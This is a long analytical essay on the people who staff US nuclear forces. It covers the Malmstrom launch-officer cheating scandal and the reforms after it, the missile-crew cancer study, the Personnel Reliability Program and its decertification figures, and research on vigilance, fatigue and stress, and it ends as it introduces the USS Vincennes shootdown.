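Investigators found the shared test answers by accident, on phones they had seized while looking into drug use by several Air Force officers, three of them launch officers at Malmstrom. The monthly tests covered the handling of launch codes, missile operations and emergency war orders. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson led Global Strike Command, which is responsible for the missiles and the nuclear bombers. He said at a press conference in March 2014 that the sharing might have started in November 2011 and had gone on until November 2013, and that four officers were at the centre of it (U.S. Air Force, *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials*, 2014).

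Reported totals differ because the case kept growing. In a January 2014 briefing the Air Force gave a figure of 92 officers, and by March it was 100. An inquiry under Lieutenant General James Holmes reviewed 88 cases and upheld 79, involving roughly two in every five launch officers at the base. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down the 79: 28 officers had both sent and received answers, four had only sent them, 39 had only received them, three had asked for answers without getting any, and five had known about the cheating and kept quiet. The Air Force cleared nine others, and its criminal investigators kept other cases, most of them about classified material.

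None of the senior officers who lost their posts had cheated. Stanley resigned, and the Air Force removed nine leaders below him, including the commanders of all three missile squadrons, for failing to supervise their crews. The punishments for the launch officers were mostly mild. *A year later* (Lowther, 2015), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Adam Lowther, a member of the Holmes team, reports that 16 officers forfeited pay and received a reprimand, most of the rest got lesser administrative action, and four cases were still open.

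The pass mark was 90 per cent, and both Wilson and Lowther say that nobody cheated in order to pass, so the case doesn't show that crews were unable to launch their missiles. But for two years commanders could learn very little about what their crews knew from the monthly scores, which they were using to choose whom to promote.

### Why a pass was not enough

Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said some commanders had decided promotions on test scores alone. An officer who scored 95 per cent passed comfortably but still fell behind a colleague who scored 100. Launch officers also believed that any error would draw attention from senior leaders and might end a career. Sharing answers removed that risk, and it probably felt like helping a friend.

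Supervisors made the sharing easier. The Holmes inquiry, as quoted in the Observer-Reporter, concluded that leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" ways of looking after crew members who might fall short. In its survey at Malmstrom, 60 per cent of respondents said that their squadron leaders knew about the cheating. Some officers had arrived from the training school in California already expecting help with tests. Stanley, however, blamed the "extraordinary selfish actions" of the officers involved in his resignation note and complained that no airman had warned a superior. He may have been right that nobody did, but crew members who thought their squadron leaders already knew had little reason to report it.

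Wilson said that the same fear had kept people from identifying their weaknesses and working on them. This is a serious fault in a nuclear force, because safety depends on people admitting errors while they are still small. The launch system has paired officers and backup centres, so it does not need each person to be perfect. Holmes called the demand for zero defects "unrealistic and unobtainable", and Hardison had used similar words. Yet in November 2013, days before the RAND story appeared, the Secretary of Defense, Chuck Hagel, had told nuclear staff that "perfection must be the standard".

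Lowther traces the pressure back to the end of the Cold War. The Air Force dissolved Strategic Air Command in 1992 and put the missile force under commanders who were mainly interested in tactical aircraft and, later, space. Between 1993 and 2009 it cut staff repeatedly, and the squadrons lost many of the mid-level officers who would have taught new lieutenants. In 2007 a bomber crew flew from Minot to Louisiana with several nuclear warheads that nobody realised were on board, and in 2008 the Air Force learned that it had mistakenly shipped nuclear weapon components to Taiwan. The Air Force responded to both incidents with much harder inspections and published the results. The undermanned missile force therefore had less time and more examiners, and its members could see that they had poor career prospects. In a 2010 doctoral study, Christopher Ewing, a former Minot launch officer, surveyed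 99 colleagues and found that 71 had not chosen the assignment.

This account fits what crews told RAND a year before the scandal broke, when they had no need to excuse cheating. But it doesn't explain why the Air Force reported no cheating at the other two bases, which had the same tests and inspections. Either the cheating required more than pressure, such as a few officers willing to organise the sharing of answers, or the investigators didn't look hard enough. When a reporter asked whether Holmes had asked officers at the other bases directly about cheating, Wilson said that Holmes had asked "specific questions to focus groups" and that the evidence did not lead outside Malmstrom. One officer in a Malmstrom discussion group said that cheating had been going on for years.

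### What the Air Force changed

The Air Force first made the monthly tests pass or fail, as it had done with the yearly evaluation around 1988. It then replaced those tests with an extra simulator session, where a crew could make mistakes without losing its permission to stand alert. Crew commanders were to take more responsibility for training their deputies. "It is okay to fail," Wilson told the crews at Malmstrom, referring to training, where a mistake does no harm and shows what someone still has to learn.

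The Air Force also asked junior staff what else was wrong. A team drawn largely from the missile bases interviewed 835 people, surveyed about 1,800 more and made over 300 recommendations. According to Lowther, the Air Force moved $160 million to the missile force and bought 95 new trucks to replace some that had over 200,000 miles on them. Cleaners scrubbed the launch centres from top to bottom for the first time since they were built. Global Strike Command received money for 1,102 more posts, over 700 of them in the 20th Air Force. Each squadron got two extra mid-level officers, and launch officers could expect three years on crew, then three as instructors or evaluators. The Air Force also created a medal for nuclear duty and loosened some local rules on reliability screening.

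Lowther went back to the bases after a year, spoke to more than 50 people and found "a stark contrast". He is well informed, but he had served on one of the teams that recommended the changes. He reports that 98 per cent of the recommendations were "implemented", but this includes those still in progress. Some experienced officers told him they feared that the next commander would move the money and people elsewhere, as had happened after the Cold War. His interviews also can't show whether burnout fell. Measuring that would require giving RAND's questionnaire to a much larger group and repeating it over several years, as Hardison and colleagues recommended.

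### Old launch centres and the cancer study

Nearly all the officers who filled in RAND's questionnaire will have moved on, so the scores don't describe the crews of 2026. Some of the conditions behind the scores remain. The United States has 50 fewer missiles on alert than it had in 2013, but it needs as many officers underground. In 2025 a visiting correspondent described a pattern of one shift every three days. That would come to about ten alerts a month, two more than the norm at the time of RAND's study, though the figure rests on a reporter's description rather than a staffing record, and crews may not keep that pattern up all month. The launch centres are more than 60 years old, and another generation of officers will work in them if Sentinel does not enter service until 2038.

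The age of these centres has also been a health worry since 2023. That January an officer in the Space Force, to which many former launch officers had transferred, gave a briefing on colleagues with cancer. At least nine people who had served as launch officers at Malmstrom had non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, and one had died. TRT World's *US nuclear strike chief seeks cancer review of missile launch officers* compares this with a national rate of about 19 new cases per 100,000 people a year and notes that only about 400 people at the base were launch officers or their support staff. A fair comparison would require knowing how many people had held the job and over how many years.

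The Air Force began a large study, whose results have changed several times:

- In March 2024 it reported higher rates of breast and prostate cancer among missile staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Study Shows Higher Rates of Some Cancers in ICBM Personnel* notes that the data probably covered less than a quarter of the cases the study would eventually capture.
- In October 2024, with records from the Department of Veterans Affairs and other registries, the difference disappeared, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Update to Study Finds No Higher Cancer Rates in Missile Community*.
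- In March 2026 the Air Force reported raised rates of testicular cancer and Hodgkin lymphoma, compared with people in other Air Force jobs (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Cancer Study Finds Increased Rate of Two Cancers* has the announcement).
- On 16 October 2026 it told staff at an online meeting that the latest results indicated no environmental cause, as Minot Daily News' *Air Force leaders give update on cancer study* (2026) reports.

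Incomplete data can produce changes like these even if nobody hid anything. A study that compares many kinds of cancer will also find a few high rates by chance. Hodgkin lymphoma is a different disease from the one that started the scare, and Air Force Medicine states that neither of the two cancers in the March announcement is usually linked to workplace exposures in adults. A separate analysis found no increase in cancer deaths, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the October announcement was about causes, so it doesn't disprove the higher rates reported in March.

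Launch officers still have reasons to be doubtful. The Air Force is investigating itself. The U.S. Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine's *Missile Community Cancer Study (MCCS) Epidemiology Study Phase 2 Brief Report* (2026) is a memo from Air Force epidemiologists to the command that runs the missiles. At the October 2024 meeting, officials asked staff to trust their methods, according to *Air Force Still Not Seeing Higher Cancer Rates Among Missileers* (2024), though the workforce had told RAND that its leaders didn't listen. Some of the suspected exposures were also part of the job. Crews used to burn classified papers inside the launch centres, and Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC Missile Community Cancer Study advances with burn tests* describes experiments to find out what they breathed in.

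The equipment also continues to cause trouble. Much of it dates from a time when manufacturers used PCBs, toxic industrial chemicals that the United States banned in 1979. In 2023 inspectors found harmful levels at two places at Malmstrom and none at F.E. Warren. Malmstrom has since replaced a contaminated electrical panel at one of its alert facilities. *Malmstrom physical remediation upgrade demonstrates Air Force investment in missile Airmen* (2026), published by the military news service DVIDS, quotes the wing's deputy commander as saying that such work was a way to show crews "that what they do counts". In August 2026, during a routine inspection at F.E. Warren, an airman found PCB residue on a kit for testing missile communications. Military Times' *Contamination prompts Wyoming air base to halt Minuteman III communications testers* (2026) reports that a check of eight such kits found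 possible residue on six, and that the command stopped using them. The airman returned to duty with no ill effects, and residue on a tool does not necessarily mean that the air in a launch centre contains dangerous levels of PCBs.

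## How staff are screened for psychological reliability

A tired or cynical launch officer can stay on alert as long as their commander considers them reliable. Commanders judge this under the Personnel Reliability Program, which governs entry to nuclear work, monitoring on the job, and removal. An earlier programme of this kind permanently barred Harold Hering from nuclear work. The Department of Defense sets out the rules in *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual amended in 2022. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints that manual with Air Force additions.

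### Entry checks

Launch officers hold "critical" positions, the stricter of two categories, so they first need a background investigation for a Top Secret clearance. Medical staff then review each candidate's health records, in full if the candidate has never done nuclear work. The candidate's future commander reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. New entrants also take a drug test within 30 working days before or after certification.

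The commander looks for dependability, alertness, emotional stability, sound judgement and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". Most of the evidence comes from paperwork and one conversation. If the health records are inadequate, a doctor must evaluate the candidate and may call in a mental health specialist, but there is no standardised psychological test for all candidates. Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, recommended one in 1986, but he reported in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991) that the Pentagon had not adopted it. A test might catch some disorders, although candidates who want the job can often guess which answers would disqualify them.

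The manual lists missile crews, bomber pilots and staff who handle launch codes as examples of jobs that need certification. It doesn't list the satellite and radar operators who judge whether an attack is real, although a broad category for people who could disrupt nuclear command may cover some of them. The published rules therefore deal much more with people who might misuse a weapon than with people who might misread a warning.

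### Monitoring, removal and return

After certification, officers must report anything they notice in themselves or a colleague that might make that person unreliable. Before receiving treatment, they must tell medical staff that they do nuclear work. They must also report mental health treatment that may affect their reliability, including online appointments with a civilian therapist. The Air Force tests them for drugs every calendar year. If a doctor prescribes a sedative or psychoactive drug that could impair critical decisions, the commander must be told immediately.

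Doctors choose which medical facts are relevant and can describe them in general terms to protect the patient's privacy. The commander then decides whether the officer is fit for duty. The commander sees the officer's work but also has a roster to fill. Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, cited a 1963 article in which Christy and Rasmussen reported that commanders short of people had sometimes used men they knew to be mentally unstable.

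A commander who has doubts about an officer can suspend them from nuclear duty without starting decertification. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the commander can extend it three months at a time, up to a total of one year. By then the officer must be back on duty or decertified. Suspected suicidal behaviour leads to suspension until a mental health assessment is complete. An incident involving alcohol leads to at least a suspension.

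To decertify someone, the commander gives written reasons within 15 working days and a more senior officer reviews the case. Grounds that require decertification include drug dealing, severe addiction, failure to complete alcohol treatment, loss of a security clearance, and ever having taken a drug that can cause flashbacks. In the Air Force, they also include a positive drug test confirmed by an investigation. A commander can also decertify someone because he or she has lost confidence in that person.

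Decertified officers can apply to return if the cause no longer exists. Those decertified for alcohol use disorder must complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare, and receive a favourable psychological evaluation. Air Force headquarters makes the final decision, and successful applicants go through the entry checks again.

### What the decertification figures can show

Abrams collected the Pentagon's yearly returns for 1975 to 1990, which cover all the armed services.

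| Year | Per cent decertified | People decertified | People in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4.3 | 5,128 | 119,625 |
| 1976 | 4.3 | 4,966 | 115,855 |
| 1977 | 4.2 | 4,973 | 118,988 |
| 1978 | 5.0 | 5,797 | 116,253 |
| 1979 | 4.8 | 5,712 | 119,198 |
| 1980 | 4.7 | 5,327 | 114,028 |
| 1981 | 4.8 | 5,235 | 109,025 |
| 1982 | 4.9 | 5,210 | 105,288 |
| 1983 | 4.9 | 5,085 | 104,772 |
| 1984 | 3.6 | 3,766 | 103,832 |
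| 1985 | 3.2 | 3,293 | 101,598 |
| 1986 | 2.6 | 2,531 | 97,693 |
| 1987 | 2.7 | 2,524 | 94,321 |
| 1988 | 2.8 | 2,294 | 82,736 |
| 1989 | 3.1 | 2,392 | 76,588 |
| 1990 | 2.9 | 1,900 | 66,510 |

Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of these removals. Mental, physical or character traits that commanders thought would make someone unreliable accounted for 20 per cent, courts-martial and other serious misconduct for 16, poor attitude for 15, alcohol for just over 10 and negligence for 8. (The yearly figures and the reasons both add up to 66,133, although Abrams's printed total is 66,503.)

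The 1990 figure counts people whom commanders removed over the whole year, some for negligence or a bad attitude, and leaves out anyone whose problems went unnoticed. It therefore doesn't support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear force at any one time. The number of removals depends both on how many people are unfit and on how many of them commanders find. For example, if one base has 100 unfit people and another has 25, and commanders find and remove 20 at each, both bases report 20 removals, but 80 unfit people are still at work at the first and five at the second.

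The fall in the rate after 1983 is ambiguous in the same way. Abrams found no evidence that enforcement had become lax. He also considered whether entry checks had improved, but attributed the fall mainly to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Surveys support him, although zero tolerance also gave people more reason to lie about drug use. Among military staff aged 18 to 25, nearly 40 per cent said in 1980 that they had used drugs in the past month, against about 14 per cent in 1985.

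The number of people removed from the programme for psychiatric or behavioural problems fell from roughly 1,230 in 1975 to 510 in 1990, or from about 1.0 to 0.8 per cent of everyone in it. These cases rose from about 24 to 27 per cent of all removals because total removals fell faster.

Abrams's series is too old to describe today's force. The services still have to send the Pentagon a yearly report on decertifications, with a separate count for emotional, mental and personality disorders.

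### Why people may hide distress

A launch officer who is sleeping badly after a divorce and wants to see a counsellor has to tell the clinic about the nuclear duty, and a doctor may pass the matter on to the commander. If the commander orders a suspension, colleagues will have to cover the officer's alerts and may guess why. Concealing treatment is also risky, because failing to report it can count as unreliability. The officer can avoid both problems by never seeking treatment, but that is worse for everyone.

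It is hard to know how many officers hide depression or anxiety, because those who succeed don't appear in the records. Crews who held back in their leaders' morale surveys would probably also be wary of telling a commander about their mental health. The better-documented failures involve people who kept quiet about a colleague.

In January 1989 Lance Corporal Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in a guard tower at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. For several weeks he had talked about suicide and stuck a needle and thread into his arms, and he said he was the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. According to Abrams, he would have been decertified if anyone had reported this behaviour, but nobody did. A year later Shyam Drizpaul, a missile fire-control technician on a submarine from the same base, killed two crewmates, a pawnshop clerk and then himself.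 A lawyer for Drizpaul's family disputed this account. People had known that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but none of this had reached his superiors. Such violence is too rare to show how common concealment is, but it does show that peer reporting can fail even when the signs are extreme.

Some rules make asking for help less risky. Officially, decertification is neither a punishment nor grounds for discipline. A commander may treat instability after a death, an illness or the end of a marriage as temporary and disregard it once it has passed. Victims of sexual assault can report in confidence, and a doctor can advise the commander to suspend them from nuclear duty without revealing the assault. Air Force commanders may not use the programme to remove people merely to avoid risk, and local units may not add their own requirements. The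 Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5510.35C* (2016) abolished temporary decertification, so a sailor no longer has to lose certification over a short-term problem.

Officers still have reasons to be cautious, since a decertification goes on their permanent record. The manual also lists "poor attitude or lack of motivation" under the same heading as mental disorders, so an exhausted officer who complains about the job could reasonably worry about looking unreliable. To find out whether the gentler rules have worked, the services would need to compare how many people sought treatment before and after each change.

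### The drug ring at F.E. Warren

In March 2016 investigators discovered that airmen who guarded the missiles at F.E. Warren had been buying, distributing and taking LSD for months. The Air Force disciplined 14 people, and courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing the drug, according to the Arms Control Association. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that one airman deserted to Mexico as investigators closed in.

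LSD can cause flashbacks, so under the present rules anyone who has ever taken it must lose certification. But the Pentagon had stopped testing for it before airmen guarding nuclear missiles were caught using it, according to Northeast Indiana Public Radio's *Air Force Uncovered LSD Use Among Airmen Guarding Nuclear Missiles* (2018). The airmen also used ecstasy, cocaine and marijuana. Peer reporting failed as well, probably because some of the people best placed to notice were taking part. Investigators got a key lead when one airman posted carelessly on social media.

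These were guards, who could not launch anything, and they reportedly took the drugs off duty. Air Force security troops now have a separate reliability programme with the same essential elements as the one for launch officers.

In some older cases, commanders knew about drug use and still did not remove people. Abrams describes an Army missile battalion in which 23 suspected users stayed in the programme because there was too little hard evidence to revoke their clearances. At another Army missile site, a company commander spent three months ignoring a request for drug detection because he doubted he could get replacements.

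### When both officers are unfit

The two-person rule limits what one unfit officer can do, but both members of a crew could be unfit. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of launch officers are unfit at any moment and the Air Force pairs officers at random. The chance that both officers in a given crew are unfit is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. With 45 crews on duty, the chance of at least one such crew is 1 − 0.9999^45, or about 0.45 per cent a day. Over the 16,425 crew shifts in a year, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^16,425, or about 81 per cent.

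That calculation assumes that the two officers' conditions are independent. But crew members share schedules, commanders and sometimes friends, so a drug ring or heavy overtime could affect both. If officers with an unfit partner had a 10 per cent chance of being unfit themselves, the daily risk would be about ten times as high. Dumas (2001) argues more generally that giving a task to a group does not by itself protect against error, illness or malice.

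The yearly figure could also be too high for other reasons. An officer may notice a partner's odd behaviour and report it. Commanders can avoid pairing two people they have doubts about, and the rules already forbid pairing two people who have only interim certification because their background investigations are unfinished. Many problems last for weeks, so bad shifts would tend to cluster, leaving more years with none.

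Two unfit officers also could not normally carry out an unauthorised launch by themselves, because the second vote requires four officers in two launch centres to act together. Abrams noted that any other centre could send a command to block them. On the same invented figures, two crews in the same squadron of five launch centres would both be entirely unfit about once in 3,000 years across the whole force, though shared causes would make that more frequent too. Abrams worried much less about someone "running amuck at the controls" than about people whose disorders made them bad at their jobs.

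Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, observed that no nuclear weapon had ever been launched by accident or without authorisation. This is reassuring about the safeguards as a whole, but it is little evidence that the screening works, because the codes, the paired officers and the second vote might have prevented a launch without it.

### Britain, France and the Soviet Union

In 1991, Abrams also described screening in other countries, though his account may no longer be accurate. France gave its nuclear staff a security investigation, a physical examination and a written psychological test, then re-examined them twice a year. Launch officers for its land-based missiles, which it has since retired, were volunteers with at least four years' experience. On paper, French staff had more psychological testing than American officers did.

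The Boston Globe reported the court-martial of a heroin addict who had served on two British nuclear submarines. Ten years later, Britain had no screening for nuclear staff beyond the normal checks on fitness for military service.

Abrams could not find a written description of the Soviet screening rules. The military chose recruits for its missile forces partly for their intelligence and political background, and ethnic Russians held most of the sensitive nuclear posts. He thought screening similar to the American programme probably existed, and he cited Soviet articles on psychological selection, but he had no figures on how many people were removed. His account does not cover how the Soviet Union chose its early-warning officers, and Russia may have changed the system since.

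### Healthy people in an alarm

Screening works best for conditions that leave evidence, such as alcoholism or a history of psychosis. Even then, it misses people who become ill later. The 1963 article that Abrams cited found that the Navy's most dangerous situations had involved men who showed no sign of psychiatric disturbance when they began sensitive duties.

It is even harder to predict how a healthy person will behave in the first minutes of an alarm. American commanders are supposed to choose people who can work in an emergency, but the entry checks do not test for this, and few candidates' records will show how they acted in a comparable situation. Simulator drills can show whether a crew knows the procedure, but they may not show how the crew would react to a real alarm, because the crew knows it is a drill.

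Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that unquestioning obedience to procedure and overconfidence in early-warning systems can stop people from using their judgement in a crisis. Someone with both traits could be healthy and would probably do well under the American programme, which counts unwillingness to follow rules as a warning sign. The Air Force wants such obedience in a launch centre, but an officer deciding whether a warning is false may need to be much more willing to doubt.

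## What long watches and sudden alarms do to judgement

Screening can remove people who are ill or unreliable, but healthy people also make mistakes on a long watch or in an emergency. Psychologists have studied both situations since the 1940s, mostly with volunteers who had never worked in a nuclear post. People tend to be slow to report a danger during a quiet watch, and a sudden threat can make them too quick to accept the danger they already expect.

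### Watching for a signal that hardly ever comes

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to hunt German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. The longer an operator watched the screen, the more submarines he missed. The psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find how long a shift should last. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and they had to report each skip.

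Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Later experiments on many other tasks found the same early drop, with at least half of it in the first 15 minutes. In Mackworth's study, a 30-minute break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. He also had some volunteers listen for a telephone message during the test. Waiting for the message made them worse at spotting skips, but they improved sharply when it came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. The call could not have rested their eyes, so they must have been able to see more of the skips than they had been reporting.

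Mackworth's pointer on a blank surface is a poor model of a warning centre, where staff watch several screens and computers pick out possible launches. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, which reports research led by Jack Adams, used complex displays closer to those of semi-automatic military systems. Volunteers watched between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal, and showed little or no decline over several hours, though they missed signals throughout. The National Academies describe another experiment in which people watching three displays got worse almost immediately. Complexity can therefore hold a watcher's attention or overload it, and nobody can tell from Mackworth's curve how quickly a missile-warning crew would tire.

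Breaks help during long watches. People generally notice sounds more reliably than lights, and both together more reliably still. This is a good reason to fit a siren, although it only helps with events that the computer has detected.

### Why people miss rare targets

Mackworth's skips came every minute or two, but airport screeners and radiologists look for things that may appear once in several hundred images. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often a target appeared to test whether rarity itself causes errors. People missed the target 7 per cent of the time when it was present in half the images and 30 per cent of the time when it was present in only 1 per cent of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

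There are two possible reasons for this. People might become worse at telling a target from its background, or they might demand more evidence before they say that they have found one. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing the hit rate (how often people report a target that is there) with the false-alarm rate (how often they report one that is not). If z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, then:

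- sensitivity, or the ability to tell the difference, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- the criterion, or reluctance to report a target, is −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For example, an observer with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 would catch 84 per cent of targets and raise a false alarm on 16 per cent of the other images. If the criterion rose to 1 and sensitivity stayed the same, the observer would catch only 50 per cent of targets but raise false alarms on about 2 per cent of the other images.

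*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were 1.8 standard deviations more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, a very large effect. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, changed by only 0.13, which was indistinguishable from zero. The 1.8 figure is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with enough data to include. Professionals were no less prone to the effect than novices.

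This reluctance is partly useful in a nuclear warning centre, because real attacks are so rare that staff should want strong evidence before reporting one. If one in 10,000 ambiguous events were a real attack, the observer with the neutral criterion would raise about 1,600 false alarms over 10,000 events, and the reluctant one about 230. But the reluctant observer would have only an even chance of recognising the real attack. Which criterion is better depends on how harmful each mistake would be, which depends on whether the country would launch on warning or wait for explosions.

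Feedback makes people even more reluctant. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when the experimenters told people after each image whether they had been right. Warning staff have had decades of one-sided feedback, because every report of a nuclear attack on their country has been false. Drills have the opposite effect, because simulated attacks are common. The National Academies report that people who practise with frequent signals go on detecting more of them after the signals become rare. Such practice may also make staff readier to believe a false alarm. Wolfe and other researchers tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also produced more false alarms. Having two people search together did not help, so a second officer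 may not catch what the first one missed.

A newer method is to slip known test targets into the work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this reduced misses, but mostly for targets of the same kind as the tests. Staff who drill on a mass attack might therefore gain little help in recognising an unusual one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues instead that people miss rare things because their thoughts drift. If so, crews may need more interesting work between alarms as well as better drills.

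Even the rarest targets in these experiments are far more common than a nuclear attack. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a screening game in which players found 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. It would be wrong to extrapolate from these results to an event that has never happened. The players searched cluttered pictures unprompted, whereas an early-warning computer sounds an alarm and shows staff where to look, so staff are more likely to misjudge a warning than to overlook it. The experiments are therefore better evidence about staff who search raw sensor data than about staff who respond to an alarm.

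### Sleep on alert

Night work adds to the problem. *Sleeping under the Ocean* (Trousselard, Leger and colleagues, 2015) cites figures showing that about half of shift workers sleep badly and a quarter have impaired alertness. Unlike most shift workers, missile crews can sleep at work, but they must be ready to launch when they wake.

The Air Force examined crew fatigue in July 1977, when it was replacing the longer early Minuteman shifts with 24-hour alerts to reduce staffing. In *Minuteman Missile Crew Fatigue and 24-Hour Alerts*, Storm and Gray (1978) followed 12 two-man crews at Malmstrom for ten days, including two alerts. The officers rated their fatigue and gave urine samples four times a day, and each morning they recorded how long they had slept.

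| Night | Average sleep |
|---|---|
| Before an alert | 7.2 hours |
| On alert | 5.9 hours, usually in two or three blocks |
| After an alert | 9.7 hours |
| Other nights | 8.1 hours |

Officers were moderately tired by the end of an alert, and their urine showed signs of extra bodily effort, but they recovered from both after one night at home. Storm and Gray concluded that the schedule was realistic as long as crews had at least two nights at home between alerts. They estimated that a crew that got no sleep would start making more errors after 36 to 48 hours, especially between two and six in the morning.

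The study's weakness is that nobody tested how well the officers did their jobs. The researchers inferred from the ratings that crews were still effective, and missing data reduced the fatigue analysis to nine crews. Angus and Heslegrave pointed out in *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance* that undemanding tasks and infrequent tests can hide the effects of lost sleep. They kept volunteers awake for 54 hours in a simulated command post and tested them continuously. Fatigue ratings taken four times a day could easily miss ten minutes of poor performance at 4 a.m.

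A ten-day study in summer is also weak evidence about fatigue that builds up over a tour of several years. One alert every three days leaves only the two nights at home that Storm and Gray recommended, so bad weather or a class can cut officers' time at home below that level. The *Silver Lining Study* (2024) cites a 2020 health survey in which 76 per cent of the missileers who responded said they struggled to be rested for duty, and 29 per cent said they never felt adequately rested. Tired officers may have been more likely to reply, but even so, these answers are hard to reconcile with the reassuring results from 1977. In 2007 the Air Force introduced 72-hour alerts with three officers, which saved nearly two million miles of driving. It later went back to two officers and 24 hours because the longer shifts had strained training and evaluation, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

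People also perform worse just after waking. Sailors woken at night reacted more slowly, did fewer sums and had less steady hands than in the afternoon, and they showed no clear recovery between 4 and 15 minutes after waking. Such grogginess usually wears off within 15 to 30 minutes. Warning staff on shift should already be awake, but one of the two missileers in a launch centre may be asleep, and so may the president. On Blair's schedule for a Russian attack, a president woken in the fifth minute would decide between five and twelve minutes after waking, and so might still be groggy.

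### Seventy days under the sea

The crews of ballistic-missile submarines are much more isolated than missileers. In 2011 the crew of the French submarine *Le Téméraire* spent a 70-day patrol without daylight or contact with their families. Twenty of the 100 men volunteered for a sleep study, and Trousselard and colleagues analysed data from 19 of them. Electrodes recorded their sleep on the 21st and 51st nights. The men also filled in questionnaires about mood and sleepiness and gave urine samples for cortisol tests.

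The men slept an average of 406 minutes on the first of these nights and 393 on the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their cortisol levels and their own ratings of their sleep did not change significantly. Of six mood scores, only confusion worsened significantly, from 0.9 to 2.3. With that many comparisons, one such result might be due to chance, although fatigue and depression also rose by amounts just short of significance.

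In this small study, seven weeks of isolation without daylight made no visible difference to the men's sleep, which suggests that isolation does not always wear people down. The schedule probably helped. The lights followed a 24-hour day, no one did operational work for more than four hours at a stretch, and each man had eight-hour periods set aside for sleep. American submariners in an earlier study lived on an 18-hour day, and their body clocks did not adjust to it. Commanders can change a schedule much more easily than they can reduce a submarine's isolation.

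The study can't show that the patrol was harmless. It had no measurements from before departure, so the men's sleep could have worsened in the first three weeks and then stayed poor. The researchers also recorded them on the night of the work cycle when they were likely to sleep best. Because the study included only 19 men, the published figures don't rule out a loss of about 40 minutes' sleep between the two nights. Nobody tested whether the men could stand a watch or make a hard decision.

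### What sudden stress does to thinking

An alarm changes the problem from staying attentive to thinking clearly. People focus on the danger and notice less of everything else. This helps if they have identified the threat correctly, but if they haven't, they may miss the evidence of their mistake.

Stress can also make people stop looking for alternatives too soon. In a 1987 experiment, the psychologist Giora Keinan gave people multiple-choice problems under the threat of electric shocks. They were more likely than unthreatened volunteers to answer before they had looked at all the options, and they looked through them less systematically. In 2009 Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf found that stress can make people act out of habit. Some volunteers held a hand in ice-cold water before the whole group learned which choices would bring them particular foods. After eating as much of one food as they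 wanted, the stressed volunteers kept making the choice that led to it, while the others tended to switch.

These effects are real but usually small in the laboratory. Grant Shields, Matthew Sazma and Andrew Yonelinas combined many such experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis, *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions*. Stress lowered working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) by about 0.2 standard deviations and the ability to switch between ways of thinking by about 0.3. It also made people about 0.2 worse at ignoring distractions, but about 0.3 better at stopping themselves from responding. With an effect of 0.2, the average stressed person still does better than about 42 per cent of unstressed people, and a small experiment will often find no effect.

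A real alarm could have a larger effect, because it is far more frightening than a bucket of ice water, or a smaller one, because military staff have trained for it. A 1996 meta-analysis by Teri Saunders and colleagues covered 37 studies of stress inoculation training, in which people learn ways to cope and then practise them under gradually increasing pressure. The training reduced anxiety and moderately improved performance.

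What people practise matters as much as how calm they are. If people under stress fall back on habit, stress should do least damage to procedures they have rehearsed hundreds of times. A missileer who has made launching "second nature", as Lieutenant Luft put it, might carry out the steps very well under stress. A warning officer, however, needs a habit of checking for other explanations, and will not learn it from drills in which every alarm is a real attack.

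### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and Iranian fighters used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot it down with two missiles. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, and all 290 people on board died.

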